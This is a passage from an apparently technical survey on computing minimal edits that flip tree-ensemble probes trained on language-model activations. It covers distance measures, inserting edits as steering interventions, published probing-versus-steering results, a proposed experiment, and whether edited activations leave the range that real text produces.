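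In *Don't Explain Noise*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022) trained two random forests that differed only in the random choices made during training, and used OCEAN's integer program to compute minimal edits that flipped the first forest's prediction. The share of these edits that also flipped the second forest's prediction ranged from 92% on COMPAS to 17% on Spambase.

Their explanation treats each tree as a random draw. Let p(x) be the probability that a newly trained tree votes for the new label at x. The trees are independent once the data is fixed, so the number of votes for the new label in a forest of N trees follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and p(x). If p(x) is exactly one half, a new forest assigns the new label to x only about half the time, even if N is very large. For a 90% chance that it assigns the new label, p(x) has to be about 0.56 with 101 trees, or 0.52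 with 1,001.

The first forest's share of votes estimates p(x), so Forel and colleagues raise the share that the solver must reach, which changes one number in the program. On seven of eight datasets, this alone made the edits robust and only slightly longer. On the eighth, Spambase, they also had to allow for error in the estimate. A search for the shortest edit tends to pick points where this forest's votes overstate p(x), and there are many such points with Spambase's 57 numerical features. A probe on thousands of coordinates would probably need an allowance too.

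Keeping edits realistic didn't make them robust in these tests. The isolation-forest constraint made edits considerably longer, but they still often failed on the second forest. RobX, which Forel and colleagues could only run on Spambase, wasn't robust there either. Forel and colleagues' binomial argument requires independently trained trees, so it covers random forests but not XGBoost, where each tree depends on the ones before it.

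For a probe, this check requires only a few extra training runs, and we can use it to reject an edit before we write anything into the network. It misses any mistake that every retrained probe shares, such as relying on punctuation to recognise AI-written text.

### Distances that account for correlation

Some combinations of coordinates are common in real activations and others almost never occur. Mahalanobis distance reflects this by using the covariance matrix Σ of the activations. The length of an edit δ is

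√(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ),

which measures the edit in standard deviations and takes correlations into account.

Suppose u and v in the toy ensemble follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of −0.9, so that one tends to be low when the other is high. The squared Mahalanobis length of an edit (δu, δv) is then

(δu² + 1.8 δu δv + δv²) / 0.19.

The table compares three edits from (0, 0) that flip the label. Since the starting point is also the mean, we can calculate how many activations are at least as unusual as each edited one.

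| Edited point | Euclidean length | Mahalanobis length | Activations at least this unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 4.47 | 1 in 22,000 |
| (0, 1.8) | 1.80 | 4.13 | 1 in 5,000 |
| (−1.62, 1.8) | 2.42 | 1.80 | 1 in 5 |

The shortest edit under Euclidean distance raises both u and v, which rarely rise together in this data. The shortest edit under Mahalanobis distance raises v and lowers u. No tree requires lowering u, but activations with v at 1.8 have an average u of −1.62.

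This does not fit the objective that most exact solvers use, which sums a separate cost for each coordinate. The term 1.8 δu δv depends on both coordinates, so the best value of u depends on v. The usual rule for finding the nearest point in a box also fails, because it leaves u at 0 and gives (0, 1.8). With 3,584 coordinates, there are about 6.4 million such products. Khouna and colleagues leave costs that depend jointly on several features to future work.

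The term "Mahalanobis distance" is sometimes used more loosely. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes OCEAN's objective as a Mahalanobis distance, but the formula it gives only weights each feature separately, which is the special case in which the features are uncorrelated.

Separate weights still help when coordinates have very different spreads, and they can be used with exact solvers. In *Latent-CF*, Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) tested this idea with gradient descent on a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s. They scored realism by how common each pixel's new value was in the target class. Weighting each pixel by the inverse of its typical variation raised the score from 0.105 to 0.131, almost as high as the 0.133 they got with their own method, which edits a compressed version of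 the image. On loan data, the weights made no difference. The score is calculated one pixel at a time, so it wouldn't detect an unusual combination like (1, 1).

### Computing the edit in other coordinates

We can also change the coordinates before training the trees. Let z = Wx, where x is the activation and W is an invertible matrix. If we train the ensemble on z and compute an edit δ there, we have to add W⁻¹δ to x. If δ changes only one coordinate of z, W⁻¹δ is a multiple of one column of W⁻¹, which usually has few zeros or none, so a sparse edit in z can change every coordinate of x. This matters little in the residual stream, whose individual coordinates probably mean nothing, but it is a problem when the coordinates of x are neurons and we want to change only a few of them.

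One useful choice is W = Σ^(−1/2), which gives coordinates with variance 1 and no correlations. Euclidean length in z then equals Mahalanobis length in x, so the solvers can keep their ordinary L2 objective. Boxes from trees trained on x would be slanted in the new coordinates, so the trees have to be trained on z unless the solver can handle slanted boxes. OCEAN and LIRE can, but LIRE then has to solve a small optimisation problem for each box.

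Estimating Σ takes many activations. A set of 1,024 examples has no variation in at least 2,561 of 3,584 directions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse. Unlabelled text can supply the additional activations, and adding a small constant to every variance keeps directions with almost no variance from dominating the distance.

Principal component analysis rotates the activations and orders the new coordinates by variance. The rotation preserves L2 lengths but not L1 or L-infinity lengths. In the Gaussian example, the first component is (u − v)/√2, with variance 1.9, and the second is (u + v)/√2, with variance 0.1. The edit to (1, 1) lies entirely along the second component, so trees trained on the first alone can't produce it.

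With real activations, we might restrict the edit to the first 50 components and add it to the original activation, leaving the rest unchanged. The edit then changes only directions in which activations vary a lot. But the network may depend on a direction with little variance, like the one that influenced Llama-2-7B's answers about birth years, and a probe limited to the leading components could easily miss it.

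An activation x cannot be recovered exactly from its sparse autoencoder features. The encoder computes the features f from x, and the decoder turns them into an approximation x̂, with reconstruction error e = x − x̂. If we edit the features and write the decoder's output into the network, we also remove e, so the activation changes even when the edit is zero. *Latent-CF* has the same drawback, because it returns the decoder's output as the edited input. We can keep e by decoding the features before and after the edit and adding only the difference to x.

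The edited activation may still not have the feature values we chose. Suppose feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder measures each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. Starting from an activation of (0, 0), we raise feature 2 to 1 by adding (0.6, 0.8). When we encode the result, feature 2 is 1, but feature 1 has also risen to 0.6. A tree that tests whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5 now sends the activation down a different branch, and the label may flip back. The solver's proof covers only the feature values it returned, so we have to encode the edited activation and rerun the trees on the new values.

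## From a flipped label to changed behaviour

Once an edit has flipped the trees' label, we apply it to the network's activations and run the remaining layers without using the trees again.

### Inserting the edit

Researchers usually insert an edit with a hook, a function that runs after a chosen layer ℓ. The hook takes the layer's activation x, computes the edit δ, and passes x + δ to layer ℓ + 1. The trees have to be trained on activations from layer ℓ, because a threshold learned at one layer doesn't apply at another.

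Turner and colleagues inserted their wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL. It had some effect even at the first layer, worked best at layer 6, and grew weaker at later layers. The layer where a probe is most accurate is not reliably the best layer to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of speech models. For speakers' sex or gender in Whisper, the correlation between the two was 0.004, with the best probe at layer 9 and the best steering at layer 23. For speakers' age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64.

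We also have to choose which tokens to edit. Turner and colleagues add their vector at a few positions in the prompt. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) adds one at every token, in both the prompt and the model's output.

A tree edit probably has to be repeated during generation. An edit made after layer ℓ can reach later tokens only through attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, in the layers above ℓ. So if the model picks the same next token as it would have without the edit, the edit changes neither the layer-ℓ activation at that token nor the label the trees give it. If that label is still the old one, we need to search for a new edit.

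A steering vector adds the same δ at every token, while a tree edit may change different coordinates at different tokens. Suppose an attention head averages evenly over 25 edited tokens. The average edit is as long as a single edit if all 25 are identical, but only a fifth as long (1/√25) if they have equal length and no two change the same coordinate. Cascioli and colleagues found that edits computed for the same ensemble tend to change the same few coordinates, so the average of real edits would probably fall between these two lengths.

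The training set should include activations from the token positions we plan to edit, because trees trained only on the last token of each text, as Kantamneni and colleagues' probes were, may be inaccurate in the middle of a sentence.

### What the search leaves out

For a small edit, the output changes by approximately Jδ. Here J is the network's Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of its outputs with respect to each coordinate of the activation. If g is a single measure of behaviour, such as the gap between the log-probabilities of a positive and a negative word, its change is

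Δg ≈ Σᵢ (∂g/∂xᵢ) δᵢ.

Training the trees does not use the slopes of g, and neither do the solver's objective or constraints, so a coordinate can strongly affect the label but have almost no effect on the output.

For example, suppose u = c + n and v = n, where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is noise. If the noise is large, neither coordinate alone predicts c well, but u − v equals c exactly. The difference-of-means vector is (1, 0), because only u changes with the concept. A linear probe has weights (1, −1), so its shortest edit changes v as much as u. An ensemble can approximate the same rule, and from (0, 0) its label flips if u rises by about 0.5 or if v falls by about 0.5. These two edits are equally short, so the solver may return the one that changes only v. If the later layers read the concept from u, that edit won't change the behaviour.

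Redundancy causes a similar problem. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) gives the example of a 32-number activation in which two neurons both encode whether something is an animal or a vehicle. A probe may rely on one of them while the network relies on the other. The paper proposes training the probe with dropout, which hides random inputs so that the probe has to use both neurons. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) applies the same idea to language models.

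Random forests already do something like this, since each split considers only a random subset of coordinates. If half the trees use each copy and all votes have equal weight, changing one copy produces a tie, so requiring a margin forces the edit to change both.

*What if This Modified That?* (2021) computes edits by gradient descent on neural-network probes and writes them back into a language model. It treats an edit that changes the probe's output but not the model's as evidence that the probe and the model are misaligned.

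We could also give the solver the gradient ∂g/∂x, which one backward pass through the network computes at the current activation. An integer program such as OCEAN's would need only one more linear inequality, requiring Σᵢ (∂g/∂xᵢ) δᵢ to exceed a chosen amount. This might produce better steering, but a change in behaviour would then be weaker evidence about the trees, because the network's gradient would have helped choose the edit.

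### How large a tree edit is

If a concept's two class means differ by 0.1 standard deviations in each of 4,096 coordinates, they are 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4 apart. A tree edit might move five coordinates by 0.3 each, all towards the target mean. Its length is 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67, but very little of that lies along the line between the means.

| Edit | Length | Share of the distance between the means |
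|---|---|---|
| Tree edit | 0.67 | 0.4% |
| Tree edit, enlarged ten times | 6.7 | 3.7% |
| Difference of means, shortened to match the tree edit | 0.67 | 10.5% |
| Full difference of means | 6.4 | 100% |

We would have to move each of the same five coordinates by about 82 standard deviations to cover the whole distance. The tree edit would also barely change the output of an independent linear probe. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the best linear boundary lies 3.2 from each mean, and the tree edit moves the activation only 0.02 towards it.

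The example assumes that later layers read the concept from all coordinates equally. If they read it from a handful of neurons and the trees split on those neurons, a short edit could be enough.

The effect of an edit also depends on the length of the activation, because each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. At the layers Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the average activation length was about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. An edit of length 1 is 0.06% of the average length in the Qwen model and 3% in the Llama model, so edit lengths can be compared between models only after dividing each by the model's typical activation length.

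Rounding can undo a flip, and it gets coarser as values grow. In bfloat16, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If a tree splits at 10.0625 and the solver crosses the threshold by 0.0001, the new value of 10.0626 rounds back to 10.0625, which the tree still sends left. The next bfloat16 value above the threshold is 10.125. In this range, a margin wide enough to keep the edit across the threshold after rounding adds at most 0.14 to the L2 length of a five-coordinate edit.

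Rounding can erase part of an edit that changes every coordinate. A vector of length 0.67 spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates changes each one by about 0.01. In bfloat16, this change disappears in any coordinate above 4, where neighbouring values are at least 0.03 apart. Comparisons of short edits should therefore use 32-bit precision in the edited layers, or measure each edit after rounding.

Steering vectors that work can be far larger than the changes a model makes by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, gave models prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, and shuffled versions of the same prompts in which the answers no longer matched. They then tried to restore the task with a steering vector at one layer. The vectors that worked were much longer than the natural difference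 between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts: 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At full size, they had 54% (Qwen) and 82% (Llama) of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one. Scaled down to the natural difference, they had 0.7% and 1.7% of that effect. These results come from one task per model, which they chose because steering worked well on it.

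A small edit in the same paper did change behaviour. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write out a running state as it followed a sequence of moves. They then changed one hidden bit of that state in the model's activations, using a difference of class means restricted to 16 directions. The model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases for one set of rules and 91% for another, compared with about 2% for random edits confined to 16 directions. One or two directions out of 3,584 were enough for the full effect. So a narrow edit can control behaviour if it changes what the later layers use.

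### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Several studies have measured both how well a direction detects a concept and how well it steers the model. They are relevant to whether flipping a label changes behaviour, but they tested linear directions or single features rather than trees.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts on two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, picked the best on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

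| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The linear probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. In the two autoencoder rows, choosing the feature that best separated the training examples greatly improved detection but didn't improve steering. These rows are closer to what a tree does, because a tree chooses its splits by the same kind of criterion.

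A method can also score well on steering because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for this by comparing directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. They tested a whole family of directions,

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ sets how much the covariance counts. As λ grows, w turns towards the difference of means. Smaller values correct for noise, as the u − v probe does.

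In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, detection was best when λ was about equal to the average variance, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference of means had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, but for sentiment it steered about as well. Emneby and colleagues' ridge probe fits the same pattern, since its penalty on large weights plays the role of λ.

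If the Jacobian argument is right, directions built from gradients should steer better. Drechsel and Herbold (2026) tested this on 15 tasks and ten models in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*. They computed one direction from average differences in activations and another from average differences in gradients (the slopes of the model's prediction error with respect to the activations). The gradient directions detected concepts less well but changed the probability of the target word about twice as much. Most of this advantage disappeared when they used all layers instead of choosing a layer for each task.

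Timing may explain part of the advantage. The activation differences came from positions where the target word was already in the text, while an intervention has to act before the model produces that word. Drechsel and Herbold also measured effects only on the next word, so the result may not extend to longer text.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores autoencoder features separately for input and output. The input score measures whether a feature fires on the words associated with it, and the output score measures whether amplifying it makes the model produce those words. In Gemma-2-2B and 9B, features rarely scored high on both. Input features were mostly in early layers and output features mostly in late ones. One feature that fired on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and almost no output score. Amplifying it more strongly had no useful effect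 and eventually reduced the text to repetitions of "school".

Arad and colleagues report that removing features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective. With this filter, they scored 0.546 and 0.470 on two layers of Gemma-2-9B in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where Wu and colleagues had reported 0.191 and 0.140. But their set-up scored 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter, so filtering accounts for only part of the gain. The filter could still help a tree ensemble if we calculated output scores first, with one forward pass per feature, and trained the trees only on features that can affect the text. However, those features may be poor at detecting the concept.

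Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the effect of steering a feature can change with the steering strength. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B seemed to represent disclaimers about being an AI, which appeared in 87.5% of unsteered answers to questions about the model's identity. Strongly suppressing the feature reduced this to 3.1%, as expected from its label, but strongly amplifying it removed the disclaimers altogether. At a medium positive strength, the model often produced contemplative musings instead.

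Tree edits usually change several coordinates, and features can have effects in combination that none of them has alone. Testing each coordinate separately would therefore not show what the whole edit does. Suppressing three of the Qwen features together produced recipes and instructions filled with meaningless placeholder codes in 7 of 72 responses. Suppressing a single feature, with a similar overall change to the activation, produced them in 1 of 90 responses, and random directions produced them in 6 of 2,400. Suppressing five other sets of three features never produced them.

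In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about real and invented places, people and events. A linear probe perfectly separated real from invented ones from layer 5 onwards. Adding the difference-of-means vector made the model fabricate more answers instead of fewer, so this vector is not always a safe choice either. Switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished real from invented names at layer 15 changed nothing. An edit to a few neurons chosen by a tree could fail in the same way.

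### Where probe directions do steer

Other probe directions do change behaviour. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports steering along probe directions for 32 combinations of model and concept, with the edit spread over five neighbouring layers. An outside judge picked the response steered towards the intended side in 63% to 97% of pairs, with a median of 82%, where chance is 50%. This test is easier than the one in *AxBench* because the judge only has to notice a difference in the right direction.

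Sadeghi and Becker also trained a probe to predict when a model would have no correct answer to a factual question. They tested steering on questions to which the model had given inconsistent wrong answers. Steering Qwen along the probe's direction raised the share of these questions it declined to answer by 28 percentage points, compared with 30 points for the difference of means. In Gemma, each method raised the share by 18 points. In Llama, the probe's direction raised it by 32 points and the difference of means by 44. K-Steering and Recursive Feature Machines, which use nonlinear probes, have also steered generated text.

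Gemma-2-2B wraps JSON (a data format) in code-block markers unless told not to. Galeone and colleagues found one direction that both separated wrapped from unwrapped output and removed the markers when they added it. They read this direction from the model's output weights for the two opening tokens. Adding it had no effect below a strength of 2.5 and worked every time above 3.5. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect. The first-order estimate Jδ would miss this threshold because it predicts an effect proportional to the strength.

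### An experiment on tree edits

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses an XGBoost probe to detect a language model's uncertainty, but no one appears to have published a test of an edit computed from such a probe.

Such a test would need only existing software and open models. Gemma-2-9B is a natural choice, since Kantamneni and colleagues trained XGBoost probes at its layer 20 and Wu and colleagues measured steering at the same layer of the instruction-tuned version. For each concept, the experiment would compare these edits on the same prompts:

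| Edit | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Minimal tree edit | This is the edit under test |
| The same edit, enlarged in steps | It may have the right direction but be too small |
| Difference-of-means vector | Shows whether the concept can be steered from this layer |
| Linear-probe edit | Shows whether the trees add anything to a simpler classifier |
| Random edits of equal size and sparsity | Measure the effect of disturbing the network in general |
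| Edits from trees trained on shuffled labels | Measure the effect of the search when there is no concept to find |

The linear-probe edit can use Cheng and Amo Alonso's projection, with the probe's penalty chosen on separate prompts. Each random edit should change the same number of coordinates as the tree edit, by the same numbers of standard deviations, with the coordinates drawn from those the trees test. Trees trained on shuffled labels detect nothing, but we can still find edits that flip them, and those edits may be even shorter because the trees have fitted noise.

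Shih and colleagues' results suggest including tree edits for an unrelated concept as a control. In Qwen, vectors for another task and other structured directions worked at least as well as the right vector when they had the same length, while a random direction was much weaker. Comparing the right vector only with random directions would have made its effect look more specific to its task than it was.

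Enlarging a tree edit, for example by doubling δ, can move the activation through the target region and out the other side, so we should rerun the trees at every size. We can also set a higher target score in the solver, which may change more coordinates instead of moving the same ones further.

Comparing the edits only at equal length may be unfair, because a dense vector and a five-coordinate edit of the same length may disturb the model by very different amounts. Also reporting the results with the edits matched by side effect, as Sadeghi and Becker do, would show whether the ranking depends on the matching method. They measure the side effect as the average KL divergence over 200 neutral sentences, a standard measure of how much the next-token probabilities shift.

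The first measure of behaviour can be the gap between the log-probabilities of target and alternative words. It needs only one edit per prompt, so there is time to run an exact solver. The second should be ratings of generated text by a judge who doesn't know which type of edit produced it. Generating text requires an edit for each token, which a fast heuristic can supply. Detecting a rise from 45% to 55% in the share of successful responses, with the usual 80% power at the 5% level, takes about 390 prompts per type of edit, or fewer if the analysis compares results prompt by prompt.

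Fluency checks have to catch more than obvious loops. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual detectors flagged no breakdown in text whose word variety had fallen to about a third of normal. They compare the share of distinct words in steered answers with the share in unsteered answers to the same prompts, and the experiment could do the same.

Independent probes, trained on different texts and with different methods, would show whether the edit also changed other classifiers' predictions about the concept. Some should read the edited layer and others later layers. These probes can't replace measures of behaviour. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) copied whole activations between prompts whose documents supported an answer and prompts whose documents didn't. This often changed the predictions of probes at later layers, but only partly influenced the generated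 text.

The combinations of results would mean different things:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The minimal edit changes behaviour more than random, shuffled-label and unrelated-concept edits do | The trees found coordinates that the network uses for the concept |
| Only enlarged edits work, and equally large control edits don't | The direction is useful, but the trees' boundary is in the wrong place for steering |
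| Enlarged tree edits and random edits work equally well | The change comes from general disturbance |
| Real-label and shuffled-label edits work equally well, and better than random ones | The search finds sensitive coordinates whatever the labels are |
| Independent probes at the edited layer flip, but behaviour stays the same | The edit changes readable information that later layers don't use at that position |
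| Only the original trees flip | The edit exploits an accident of this ensemble |
| The difference of means works and the tree edit doesn't | The concept can be steered from this layer, but the tree edit misses what matters |
| None of the edits works | The layer, token or concept is a poor choice, and the test says little about trees |

On the raw residual stream, I expect the minimal edit to change only the original trees' prediction, with little effect on behaviour or independent probes, because the edit is probably small and changes coordinates that have no special role there. A change in behaviour seems more likely when the trees are trained on neurons or autoencoder features already known to affect the output, so the experiment should include both kinds of input.

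## Whether the edits leave the range of natural activations

A tree edit can be off-manifold, specific to the classifier, or without effect on the network. These faults are easy to confuse, but an edit can have any one of them without the other two.

Suppose an activation has three coordinates and the concept is positive sentiment. In every activation that real text produces, u and v are equal, both 0 without the concept and both 1 with it, while w varies freely between 0 and 1. The later layers write a positive word when u exceeds 0.5, switch to French when w exceeds 0.5, and ignore v. These are four edits from (0, 0, 0.2):

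| Edited activation | Probe it flips | Off-manifold | Classifier-specific | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0, 0.2) | one that tests u | yes | no | no |
| (0, 0, 0.51) | one that tests w | no | yes | no |
| (0, 0, 0.3) | none | no | no | yes |
| (0, 0.51, 0.2) | one that tests v | yes | yes | yes |

A probe might learn to test w if most of the positive texts in its training data were French. Raising w then flips the probe's prediction and changes the language, but not the sentiment.

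An edit that flips the probe but leaves the model's output unchanged is classifier-specific by definition. An edit has the separate fault of having no effect only if it also fails to flip the probe, usually because it is too weak.

The three faults also require different evidence. We can compare the edited activation with real ones to see whether it is off-manifold, and compare next-token probabilities with and without the edit to see whether the edit has any effect. To see whether the edit is classifier-specific, we have to measure the intended behaviour.

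### How easily trees flip on handwritten digits

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues measured how large an edit was needed to flip the output of seven standard classifiers that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. They tuned the classifiers on 1,990 test images, then computed edits for 100 of those images that every classifier labeled correctly.

| Classifier | Test error | How they found the edits |
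|---|---|---|
| Linear, L1 penalty on weights | 1.5% | exact solver |
| Linear, L2 penalty on weights | 1.5% | exact solver |
| Boosted trees | 0.25% | exact solver |
| Random forest | 0.20% | exact solver |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers, each scored by its maximum | 0.20% | exact solver |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | heuristic search |
| Support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel | 0.25% | heuristic search |

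The tree ensembles misclassified only four or five test images, compared with about 30 for the linear classifiers. But the tree ensembles' predictions were the easiest to flip, whether the change was measured by L0, L1, L2 or L-infinity, and negligible L1 or L2 changes were enough. The support vector machine's predictions appeared to be the hardest to flip.

Heuristic search can miss shorter edits, so the neural network and the support vector machine may flip with shorter edits than the search found. This doesn't explain the trees' poor result, because they also did worse than the three other classifiers with exact edits.

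Training the boosted trees on altered images made their predictions harder to flip under L0 but easier to flip under the other three distances. The training limited how many pixels could change but not how much each could change, so it targeted L0 edits. The losses are more certain than the gain, because the solver didn't finish on this ensemble and may have missed a smaller L0 edit, while the short edits it found under the other distances do flip the label.

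If trees are equally brittle on activations, an accurate probe can have minimal edits that are too short for us to learn much about the concept from them. Trees are probably brittle partly because their output changes by the same amount whether a coordinate passes a threshold by 0.001 or by 10. An edit that moves several coordinates just past nearby thresholds therefore gets the full change in output from each one, while a linear score changes only in proportion to the distance moved.

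Pixels are an imperfect guide to activations, though. Kantchelian and colleagues chose digits partly because pixels can vary independently. The coordinates of an activation all come from the same earlier layers, so changing a few can break a relation between coordinates that always holds on real text, as the edit to u does in the example above.

A probe usually has far less training data per coordinate than the digit classifiers, which could make it more brittle. But many pixels are black in nearly every image, so a tree trained on digits can put a threshold just above black, where a tiny change crosses it. Activation coordinates are rarely this close to constant, which could make probes less brittle.

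We can also see that a 6 with a few faint specks is still a 6, so we know the flipped label is wrong. We can't judge an activation by looking at it, but we can run the later layers on it and see what they do.

### Counterfactual explanation or adversarial example

The search for a minimal edit produces both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples, and researchers disagree about whether these are the same. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent and attribute the apparent difference to semantics, since a change in a loan applicant's income means more to people than a change in one pixel. On this view, an edit to an interpretable neuron could serve as an explanation more easily than an edit to a raw residual-stream coordinate.

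Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ by definition. A counterfactual is the closest input that the classifier labels differently, whether or not the new label is correct. An adversarial example only has to be sufficiently close, but its new label must be wrong. A classifier that never makes mistakes therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For instance, the closest image to a 3 that it labels as a 9 really is a 9.

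People supply the true labels for images, but for activations we could use the network's behaviour to decide the true label. If the edited network behaves as though the concept is present, the probe's new label is correct. A classifier-specific edit then corresponds to an adversarial example, and an edit that steers as intended is a correctly labelled counterfactual. Freiesleben notes that unrealistic inputs may have no true label. This might apply to an activation so far outside the natural range that the network writes nonsense.

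Freiesleben also gives a reason to distinguish misclassified inputs from unrealistic ones. Adversarial images come from regions where the classifier has seen no data, but they are often realistic because they are so close to a real image. Completely unrealistic images tend to be further from real ones.

One explanation in Freiesleben's survey, proposed by Ilyas and co-workers in 2019, is that adversarial examples exploit real patterns that predict the label but that people don't use. A probe could similarly rely on a real pattern that the network doesn't use. An edit to that pattern would be specific to the probe even if the probe had learned the data correctly and the edited activation was natural.

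Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original input, because a longer edit can include unnecessary changes. If an edit changes both an applicant's income and gender, the applicant may conclude that gender mattered when income alone decided the loan. Heuristic tree edits can also include unnecessary changes that mislead in this way.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the methods that produce the two kinds of edit. One standard counterfactual method chooses a target score s and minimises

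(f(x′) − s)² + λ‖x′ − x‖².

If f is linear with weights w, the solution is the edit

(s − f(x)) w / (‖w‖² + λ).

With s = 0, this approaches the linear-probe edit as λ goes to zero. DeepFool, a method for finding adversarial examples, takes the same step as the linear-probe edit.

Pawelczyk and colleagues then tested logistic regression and neural networks on tabular data about criminal defendants and incomes. For each pair of methods, they measured how closely the two agreed on which features to change most, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings. Some methods searched with a generative model that keeps edits close to the data, and others followed the classifier's gradient. On the neural networks, the correlation between a counterfactual method and an adversarial one was 0.92 to 1.00 when both were of the same type and 0.63 to 0.74 when the types differed. Agreement depended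 more on whether the methods stayed close to the data than on whether they were meant to explain or to deceive.

### Steered activations that no prompt produces

Ordinary steering vectors also take activations outside the set that real text produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation that a prompt can produce without steering. "Non-surjective" here means that some activations have no prompt that produces them.

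The proof takes a steered prompt and any candidate prompt, and works as follows:

1. Let g be the squared distance between the steered activation and the candidate's natural activation. The two match only if g is zero.
2. As a function of the model's weights, g is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series around every point.
3. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability zero.
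4. There are weights for which g isn't zero, so randomly drawn weights have probability zero of producing a match.

There are only countably many prompts, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

The theorem assumes that the MLPs use a real-analytic activation function, such as tanh or GELU, and that the weights are initialized randomly from a continuous distribution. An earlier result by Nikolaou and co-workers extends it to models trained for any finite number of gradient-descent steps. Mishra and colleagues prove the theorem for random steering vectors and for difference-of-means vectors computed from a fixed dataset with at least two prompts on each side. We could choose a vector to produce a match at one token, but the activations at the next token would then almost surely differ.

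This proof doesn't directly cover tree edits. A small change in the weights can move an activation across a threshold and make the edit jump, so g is no longer analytic. The same intuition probably applies, because to stay within the range of natural activations, the edited activation would have to exactly match one of a finite number of points in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The theorem rules out only exact matches between edited activations and those that prompts produce. Even a vector that shifts one coordinate by a billionth would almost surely produce an activation that no prompt does, so the theorem can't be used to tell harmful edits from harmless ones. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work.

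They also assume exact arithmetic. In 16-bit precision, an activation with 4,096 coordinates takes 65,536 bits, while each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 17 bits. There are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible activations, so some of these prompts must share an activation. The theorem therefore describes an idealised model, though this count doesn't show that any prompt can reach a given steered activation. Mishra and colleagues' experiments gave similar results on a model with weights rounded to four bits.

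Those experiments tested steering vectors for two behaviours on three small models, with up to about a billion parameters, using ten prompts for each vector. They used an algorithm called SipIt, which recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position until one matches. SipIt recovered every original prompt from the natural activations, but found no match for the steered activations, even at the first token.

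Mishra and colleagues then chose the closest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, even under strong steering. Without steering, the model gave ordinary answers to the recovered prompts. So although the steered activations were closer to those of the original prompt than to those of the alternatives SipIt tried, they led to different answers. How close an edited activation is to a natural one is therefore a poor guide to how the network will behave.

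### Steering along a curve

How far an edit moves an activation off the manifold depends on the shape of the data. Suppose the average activations for the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line between two neighbouring days is 0.10 from the circle, while the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is 0.78 from it, close to the centre.

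Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether such detours matter. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve forms a closed loop for weekdays and months but stays open for letters and ages.

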